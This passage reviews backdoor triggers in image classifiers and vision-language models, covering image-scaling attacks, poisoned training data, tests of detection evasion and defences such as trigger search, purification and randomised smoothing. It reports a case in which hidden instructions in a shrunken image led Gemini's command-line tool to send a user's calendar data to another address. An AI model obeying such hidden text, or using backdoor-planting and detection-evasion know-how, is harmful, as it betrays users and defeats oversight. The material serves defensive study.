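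JPEG files usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which weakens triggers that change red, green and blue independently. Wang and colleagues' trigger changes them independently, but they did not test it under compression. The closest measurements are from Langelaar and colleagues' watermarking tests, in which bits spread over larger areas survived JPEG compression better. A backdoor may have an advantage over a watermark, because the network can learn whatever trace of the trigger remains if the attacker's training pictures go through the same compression.

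### Pictures that change when they shrink

A program that shrinks a picture may not use all its pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that a resizing program computes each new pixel from a small window of old ones. In some programs, the window stays the same width however much the picture shrinks. If the windows are narrower than the distance between their centres, the program ignores the pixels in the gaps. With a window σ pixels wide and a picture shrunk by a factor of β, the program reads at most (σ/β)² of the pixels. For a 2-pixel window and a picture shrunk from 256 to 32 pixels across, the limit is 1/16.

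If a program shrinks a 224 by 224 picture to 32 by 32 by copying one pixel from each 7 by 7 block, an ordinary dispersed trigger keeps its amplitude but loses most of its pattern. A ±3 pattern reaches the network as a ±3 pattern on 3,072 values, which is the same trigger the attacker would have had by starting with a 32 by 32 picture.

However, ignored pixels allow an image-scaling attack, which Quiring and colleagues credit to Xiao and colleagues. The attacker alters mainly the pixels that the resizing program reads. These are too sparse to notice at full size, but they make up the whole picture after shrinking, so the smaller picture can show something entirely different. In this one case, a large file helps an attacker against a network with a small input. The attacker has to know the resizing method and the network's input size.

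Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in such pictures. Two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, used windows of fixed width, and participants missed most attacks on them when the picture shrank by a factor of more than 5. A third library, Pillow, widens the window as the factor grows, except in its simplest method. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's two standard methods.

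One remedy is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block so that the program skips none. It can blur the picture, and faint remnants of an attack may still cause the classifier to make errors. Quiring and colleagues therefore also propose replacing each pixel that the program would read with the median of its neighbours before shrinking the picture.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide a backdoor trigger. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 by 256 and hid a black square that appeared only when the pictures were shrunk back to 32 by 32. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time, and hiding the square did not lower the success rate. At full size, the hidden square left some odd noise that a person might miss in a quick check.

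They also tested a poisoning attack that blends a faint copy of one picture into many others, without adding a trigger or changing labels. The change covered the whole picture, and they could not see it in the full-size picture even on close inspection. They conclude that image scaling is best at hiding weak changes spread over a large area. A dispersed trigger is a change of this kind, although they did not test one.

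Software could detect a widespread change more easily than the hidden square. Quiring and Rieck compared each picture with a copy they had shrunk and enlarged again. One method, based on the distribution of grey levels, caught 94.5% of the pictures with widespread changes while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. Neither method they tried could reliably detect the hidden square. An attacker could also evade much of the detection of widespread changes by matching the distribution of grey levels.

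*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) improved on this. It reports reliable detection of attacks that alter the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector, and good performance when only a small part changes. Preventing the attacks may be harder than detecting them, since *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most existing defences ineffective against an attacker who targets the resizing step and the network together.

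When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the first of these studies, Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. Five years later, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, described successful tests on commercial products. These were Google Assistant, Genspark and several interfaces to Google's Gemini models, including the web interface and a command-line tool. The images contained hidden instructions for the model, which became readable only after the system shrank the picture. In the command-line test, the model followed the instructions and sent the user's calendar data to another email address. The tool's settings let it act without asking the user first.

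These models had no planted backdoor. They followed text in a picture, which is a different weakness from a learned response to a secret pattern. The tests still matter for triggers because they show that current systems can pass the model a picture that the user has never seen. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a system has to shrink pictures, it should show the user the version that the model receives. Text inside a picture should never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

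### Triggers in vision-language models

The commercial systems in those tests use vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in words. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that a language model can process. The input is often larger than 224 by 224. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, takes 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 values. At that size, a trigger with the same L2 norm as ±4 on a 32 by 32 picture would need an amplitude of only 0.38. That is below the smallest step a file can store, so the larger input gives the attacker more choice of where to put the changes but doesn't allow a change to any pixel smaller than that step.

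Recent experiments show that picture-wide triggers work in these models. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) treats each picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The attack shifts the strengths of selected waves towards those of a second picture and leaves the positions alone. Because the positions hold most of a picture's structure, the result still looks like the original. The trigger raises or lowers the contrast of detail already in the picture, so the pixel changes differ from one picture to the next.

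The attacker in this study has full access to the model and trains it further on poisoned examples. When the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible answer.

| Model | Success, captions (Flickr8k) | Success, answers to questions (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 79.6% |

Prodhan and colleagues also report that the attack still worked after common image preprocessing. How well such a trigger survives shrinking should depend on which spatial frequencies it alters, since a smaller image cannot represent the highest ones.

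*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) compares a blended trigger with a BadNets-style patch on BLIP-2. Across three collections of captioned photographs, the blended trigger succeeded 100% of the time, while the patch succeeded between 70.9% and 94.7% of the time. The blended trigger also reduced caption quality less. However, blended patterns can be plainly visible, so this result does not show how faint a trigger can be and still work.

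An attacker may not need to tamper with the language model. Many vision-language models reuse an image encoder that someone else trained, and they can inherit a backdoor from it. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes one such attack, GhostEncoder, which uses steganography to make hidden triggers that differ between pictures, much like those of Li and colleagues.

The most direct evidence on resolution comes from *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026). Most backdoors produce one fixed response, but this attack on LLaVA lets the attacker choose the response later by changing the trigger picture. Triggers made from the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-100 performed worse than those made from the 64 by 64 pictures of TinyImageNet, which the paper attributes to resolution. The two collections also differ in their classes and photographs, so resolution may not be the only cause. The explanation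 is plausible for this kind of attack because the trigger has to specify the response, and a larger picture can carry more of that information. Higher resolution would help much less with a trigger that always produces the same response.

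## Which defences work when there is no patch to find?

Someone who downloads a trained network, or runs one on pictures from strangers, does not know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about what triggers have in common. Early defences relied on triggers being small and strong, which is true of a sticker on a stop sign but not of a pattern spread thinly over many pixels. Later defences rely on weaker assumptions, but often have greater requirements, such as full access to the network or a long search.

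| Defence | Assumption about the trigger | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | It alters an unusually small area | The network and clean pictures |
| Februus | It forms a hot spot on which the network relies | The network and a generative model |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned pictures form their own group inside the network | The network and its training set |
| Whole-image search | A small fixed pattern moves most pictures of one class to another | The network and clean labelled pictures |
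| Activation correction | It shifts the network's internal responses in one direction | The network, clean pictures and an estimate of the trigger |
| Frequency-based detection | It adds waves that are rare in photographs | Normal pictures for comparison |
| Purification | Noise and repainting destroy it but spare the object | A generative model |
| Randomised smoothing | Its L2 norm stays below a limit | A network that copes with noise |

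### Small areas and hot spots

For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest alteration that makes the network assign that label to clean pictures. Tao, Shen and colleagues write the altered picture as (1 − k)x + kp in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. Here x is the original, p is a pattern, and k is a mask with a value between 0 (keep the original pixel) and 1 (replace it) at every position. The search tries to produce the target label while shrinking the sum of the mask. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor. Its anomaly index measures how far a mask's size lies from the median, relative to the typical distance, and the usual threshold is 2.

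Neural Cleanse can miss a dispersed trigger because it measures a trigger by the sum of its mask, which grows with the sum of all the changes. The patch from the first section raised 48 values by 112 grey levels, so its changes add up to 5,376. The changes in a dispersed pattern with the same L2 norm add up to 43,008 on a 32 by 32 picture and 301,056 on a 224 by 224 one. A weighted sum can detect all three equally well if pixels are independent, but Neural Cleanse measures the dispersed pattern as 8 times as large as the patch on the small picture and 56 times as large on the big one.

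Tao and colleagues confirmed the weakness on four WaNet networks published by others, whose trigger warps the whole picture. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all four, with anomaly indices from 1.03 to 1.74. Their own search, which drops the mask and penalises the number of changed pixels, flagged all four with indices from 2.25 to 3.15, even though it also looks for a small trigger. The networks had learned low-level features of the warping, such as curly lines, which a few well-placed pixels could imitate. A search for small triggers can therefore expose a whole-image backdoor if the network has learned a local shortcut. A convolutional network might also learn one for a random dispersed pattern, but the WaNet result does not show that it would.

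Triggers are harder to search for in large pictures. On an unpoisoned ImageNet classifier, Neural Cleanse altered about 26,000 of the 50,176 pixels, and its patterns worked only 42% of the time. Tao and colleagues' search needed roughly 400 to 800 pixels and succeeded 62% of the time. Because Neural Cleanse alters about half the picture to fool a clean network, it has a poor baseline for recognising an unusually small trigger.

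Februus modifies the input image rather than the network. It maps how strongly each area influences the network's answer, removes the most influential area and fills the gap using a generative model. When the trigger is dispersed, the map highlights the object instead. In Wang and colleagues' example, the highlighted area covers most of a ship's hull, so Februus removes the ship and leaves the trigger in the rest of the image.

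### The attackers' own tests

Wang and colleagues tested their trigger against eight defences, plus simple image transformations and retraining. The table shows three of the tests.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: loss of clean accuracy | Belgian signs: success rate | Belgian signs: loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | 92.2% → 18.8% | 45.3 | 98.7% → 98.6% | 0.4 |
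| 3 × 3 median filter | 95.3% → 99.7% | 65.0 | 98.7% → 81.0% | 11.0 |
| Pruning of inactive units | 95.3% → 97.8% | 4.1 | 99.1% → 95.4% | 4.4 |

(Losses are in percentage points.)

Februus stopped most attacks on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 42.5%, which is too low for the network to be useful. It had almost no effect on the sign dataset.

The median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. For the signs, this was a fair test of the trigger because the blocks were 14 pixels wide. At that width, 73% of pixels have a 3 by 3 neighbourhood entirely inside one block, so the filter leaves most of the pattern unchanged. A pattern with a random plus or minus sign at every pixel would keep only about 27% of its strength in flat areas.

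The CIFAR-10 figures for the filter are misleading. With a 5 by 5 filter, clean accuracy was 12.1% and the attack success rate was 99.8%. A network that labelled every picture "dog", the attacker's class, would score 10% and 100%. The filter probably made the network label clean pictures "dog" as well. If so, the high success rate does not show that the trigger survived. The paper does not report how many filtered clean pictures the network labelled "dog", which is the count needed to check this.

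Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10. The anomaly index for "dog" was 0.27, far below the threshold. But the ten published mask sizes are all tiny, and each is a whole multiple, from 3 to 39, of about 0.00009. If they are averages over the picture, the mask for "dog" replaces less than half of one pixel in total. By contrast, a Neural Cleanse trigger changed 725 pixels in Tao and colleagues' example from a clean CIFAR-10 network. The search in the 2022 test may have shrunk its masks to almost nothing. If so, its failure to flag "dog" is weak evidence about the trigger.

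One defence, ABS, did detect the backdoor. It stimulates individual units of a network, reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious ones and tests how well that trigger works. On the backdoored CIFAR-10 network its best reconstruction succeeded 34.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% on a clean network, which was a large enough gap to flag the backdoor. On the signs the gap was under two points. Wang and colleagues then retrained the CIFAR-10 network to evade ABS, and the gap disappeared. Their claim that the trigger "invalidates" existing defences is therefore fair for the CIFAR-10 network only after retraining.

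### What a training set can reveal

Activation clustering sorts the training pictures of each class into two groups according to the network's internal responses. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure, with a balanced accuracy of at most 71% on the signs. The best setting caught 42% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean ones. In a set of 4,570 pictures, 228 of them poisoned, it would flag about 96 poisoned pictures and 48 clean ones. A reviewer could not see the trigger in the flagged pictures but would see that most had the wrong label. That is enough to reject a supplier's data, although deleting the flagged pictures would leave more than half of the poisoned ones in the set.

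A fixed trigger also shows up in the average of a class's training pictures. On CIFAR-10, about a third of the training pictures labelled "dog" carried the ±4 pattern, so their average contains it at about ±1.3 grey levels. Averaging 7,500 pictures cuts the ordinary variation of a pixel value from about 74 grey levels to 0.85. The average of thousands of photographs is very smooth, so coloured blocks should stand out against it once someone raises the contrast. This check would fail against triggers that differ from picture to picture. It also requires the training set, which a malicious cloud provider can withhold.

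### Searching for a small change to the whole picture

The most direct answer to a dispersed trigger is to stop limiting the search to small areas. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look for the smallest pattern, of any shape, that moves most pictures of one class to another. Their reasoning is that an unpoisoned network needs a fairly large pattern to do this to a whole class, while a backdoored network needs no more than the trigger. The test runs as follows:

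1. Choose a source class and a target class. Start from a pattern of zeros and adjust it in small steps, each raising the average probability of the target label over the clean source pictures.
2. Stop when a set share of the pictures, such as 80%, receives the target label, and record the pattern's size.
3. Repeat for every ordered pair of classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs.
4. Take the reciprocal of each size, so that an unusually small pattern gives an unusually large number.
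5. Set aside the nine largest reciprocals, because a backdoor with one target class can account for at most nine pairs. Fit a probability distribution to the other 81, allowing for the fact that they are the smaller ones.
6. Calculate how likely it is that the largest of 90 values from this distribution would be as large as the one observed. If the probability is below 5%, report a backdoor.

Some classes, such as cats and dogs, are easy to confuse, so a small pattern may be enough to make a model mistake one for the other even without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how large a pattern would account for the existing confusion and adding that estimate to the measured size.

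They report that the test was highly effective for patterns ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review from the same research group, demonstrates it on CIFAR-10 networks with an image-wide chessboard trigger. The search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. Xiang and colleagues found that when the planted pattern was fairly strong, a much weaker pattern with similar features could also set off the backdoor, which makes detection easier.

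Wang and colleagues did not include this test among their eight, although it was published three years before their paper. Their results suggest a difference that this test could detect, because the planted trigger succeeded far more often than the stronger general-purpose patterns they tried on unpoisoned networks. The gap was wider on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, so the larger images do not seem to have hidden the backdoor from this kind of search.

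The search also needs the network's internal gradients and clean examples of every class, and it only works on backdoors with a single target. The number of class pairs to test grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, from 90 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to 3,782 for the 62 classes of Belgian signs and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Tao and colleagues' search takes about four minutes per pair on ImageNet, so testing every pair in sequence would take more than seven years.

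### Correcting shifted activations

Once a defender has estimated the trigger through a search, they can use that estimate to correct the network's answers. Li and colleagues do this by reversing the shift that a successful trigger causes in the network's internal responses, without changing any trained weights.

Many networks standardise a unit's weighted sum by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored spread. If a fixed trigger t adds w·t to the sum, where w is the unit's weights, then adding w·t to the stored mean cancels it exactly, apart from clipping. In deeper layers the trigger's effect differs between pictures, so the correction can only match the overall distribution of responses. The defender adds the estimated trigger to clean pictures, compares the responses with and without it, and adjusts the stored mean and spread to make the two distributions more alike.

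Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the share of triggered pictures returned to their true class rises steadily as the correction goes from none to full. The case uses two classes of normally distributed data and a network with one hidden layer. The proof also assumes that the network classifies most clean pictures in each class correctly, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered pictures vary no more than clean ones.

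Any error in the estimated trigger carries over into the correction, and the method can be used only after a detector has found the backdoor. Li and colleagues defend detecting first because repairing a network that has no backdoor can lower its accuracy for no benefit. They could test the correction against a faint chessboard pattern covering the whole image only on small pictures, because their networks did not learn the pattern on larger ones.

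### Traces among the spatial frequencies

Frequency-based detection does not require prior knowledge of the pattern. It splits a picture into waves of different fineness and checks whether some are stronger than normal. Photographs have most of their contrast in coarse waves, so a fine random pattern adds strength to the fine waves, which are usually weak.

The simplest version measures how much neighbouring pixel values differ. The table gives the rise in the mean squared difference for the model photograph used earlier to test the watermarking filter.

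| Picture | Trigger | Rise in the mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | ±3, random sign for every pixel | 3% |
| 224 × 224 | ±3, random sign for every pixel | 24% |
| 32 × 32 | ±4, blocks 4 pixels wide | 1.5% |
| 224 × 224 | ±3, blocks 14 pixels wide | 1.7% |

The attacker has to trade the benefit of higher resolution against the risk of detection. The fine pattern benefits most from a larger picture, but it also becomes easier to detect because the photograph itself is smoother at that scale. The coarse blocks are much harder to detect, since neighbouring values differ only at block edges, but they barely benefit from the extra resolution.

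Even a 24% rise in fine detail does not show that a single picture contains a trigger. Gravel naturally has many times the fine detail of a clear sky, so the detector needs similar pictures for comparison or a large batch from one source. Smoothing the pictures in a suspect training set should also make a backdoor with a faint trigger harder to plant, since networks learn such triggers poorly from coarse components alone, as Rao and colleagues found.

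### Why random noise is a poor remedy

Adding noise to every incoming picture seems an obvious way to drown a pattern of three grey levels. In the weighted-sum model it barely helps, for the same reason that the trigger works. If a defender adds independent noise of spread s to each value, the earlier formula becomes

d′ = m√n / √(σ² + s²)

For m = 3 on a 224 by 224 colour picture, m√n is 1,164 grey levels. With σ at 73.6, d′ is 15.8 before any noise is added. Easily visible noise, with a spread s of 25, lowers it only to 15.0. To bring d′ down to 1, s has to be about 1,160 grey levels, over four times the whole range from black to white. At d′ = 1, a detector with its threshold halfway would still be right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a 32 by 32 picture, a spread of 149 is enough to bring d′ down to 1.

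Noise this strong also destroys most of the picture. Averaging the noisy values over blocks 28 pixels wide would reduce the noise from 1,160 to about 41 grey levels, but it would leave the classifier with only an 8 by 8 thumbnail of the scene.

Real networks are far from ideal detectors, so weaker noise may disable them. The success rate on the traffic signs at an amplitude of 2 implied a d′ of about 3.2. To bring this down to 1, the added noise has to be about three times the noise that now limits the network. If that limiting noise is the full variation of the pixel values, about 74 grey levels, the defender needs to add noise with a spread of about 220. If the network has filtered out everything except fine texture worth 5 grey levels, a spread of 15 is enough. The defender cannot tell which case applies from measured success rates alone.

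*BDFirewall* (2025), a defence for networks that a user can only query, treats low-visibility triggers as fragile and uses noise to disrupt them. It builds on an earlier method, SampDetox, which is based on the observation that how well a trigger withstands noise varies with its visibility. Noise also damages the features a network needs for its normal task, so *BDFirewall* then applies a repair step.

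### Regenerating the picture

The repair step uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. The model has no record of which faint details were in the original photograph, so it fills in plausible ones. Details unlike those in natural pictures tend to disappear with the noise.

A simple linear denoiser shows which triggers should survive purification. For each wave, the best linear denoiser keeps a fraction S/(S + s²) of the noisy signal, where S is the wave's usual variance in photographs and s is the spread of the noise. When s is 25, it keeps about 4% of a fine wave whose usual strength is 5 grey levels and 94% of a coarse wave whose usual strength is 100. A diffusion model is more sophisticated but is subject to the same trade-off. Purification should therefore work well against a pixel-by-pixel pattern on a large picture and less well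 against 14-pixel blocks.

May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, apply stronger noise to the pixels that most influence the model's answer. This damages less of the picture but partly brings back the hot-spot assumption. With a dispersed trigger, the strongest noise would probably fall on the object and the weakest on the background, where the trigger is just as strong.

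*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares defences on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 256 by 256. The table shows the results for a trigger called "Blended". ZIP alters the whole picture and then restores it with a diffusion model. TRIM is the paper's own method.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-10: success rate | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy |
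|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.0% | 100% | 83.3% |
| ShrinkPad | 7.1% | 41.7% | 19.5% | 65.0% |
| ZIP | 3.6% | 82.5% | 88.1% | 63.2% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 72.2% | 20.0% | 68.1% |
| TRIM | 6.1% | 87.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |

ZIP gave the best result on CIFAR-10 but almost no protection on ImageNet-10. The number of input values was similar, so input dimension cannot explain the difference. Unlike the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the ImageNet-10 images contain real detail at that size. This may matter, but the two datasets also differ in content.

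These results are weak evidence about dispersed triggers. According to the table's caption, all the triggers are 3 by 3 pixels, so "Blended" probably means a semi-transparent patch here. TRIM also depends on finding a region. It divides the picture into segments, ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it, repaints the others one at a time and checks whether the label changes. Repainting one segment removes at most a quarter of a pattern that covers the whole picture, so it will rarely change the label. TRIM did worst on a trigger that varies with the picture, where 16.3% of attacks still succeeded.

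### Guarantees and image size

The defences so far rest on experiments, and a new trigger can always behave differently. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 norm below

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, so it is 2.33 for 99%. A change of norm L moves the cloud of noisy copies by L/s standard deviations. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to that move, and the majority flips only when L/s reaches Φ⁻¹(p). L/s is also the d′ of an ideal detector that has only the added noise to contend with.

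The formula makes no assumption about how the network works, so it holds for a backdoored one too. If a picture's label has a limit of R, then either the picture contains a trigger with an L2 norm of at least R or the label would be the same without it. (In practice the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies, which adds a small chance of error.)

The same R covers a smaller change per pixel in a larger image, even though image size does not appear in the formula. With noise of spread 64 and a 99% vote, R is 149 grey levels. That covers a whole-image pattern of up to ±2.7 grey levels on a 32 by 32 colour image, but only ±0.38 on a 224 by 224 one. Covering a ±3 pattern takes noise of spread 71 at the smaller size and 500 at the larger.

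The sevenfold increase in noise is less damaging than it seems, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging a 224 by 224 picture over 7 by 7 blocks reduces noise of spread 500 to 71, the level required for a 32 by 32 picture. A defender can therefore get the same protection per pixel at either size if the network can work with the detail of a 32 by 32 picture, but loses the benefit of the higher resolution. For the same reason, shrinking a picture by averaging before smoothing lets the defender use much less noise.

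Guarantees against planting a backdoor are harder to obtain. The defender has to add noise to the training set, train many networks and let them vote, and R has to cover the combined change to all the poisoned pictures and the test picture. For the 228 poisoned traffic signs and one test sign, each with a change of norm 1,060, the combined norm is about 16,000 grey levels. Even if 99% of the networks agreed, the defender would need noise with a spread of nearly 7,000 grey levels, plus a separate argument to cover the changed labels.
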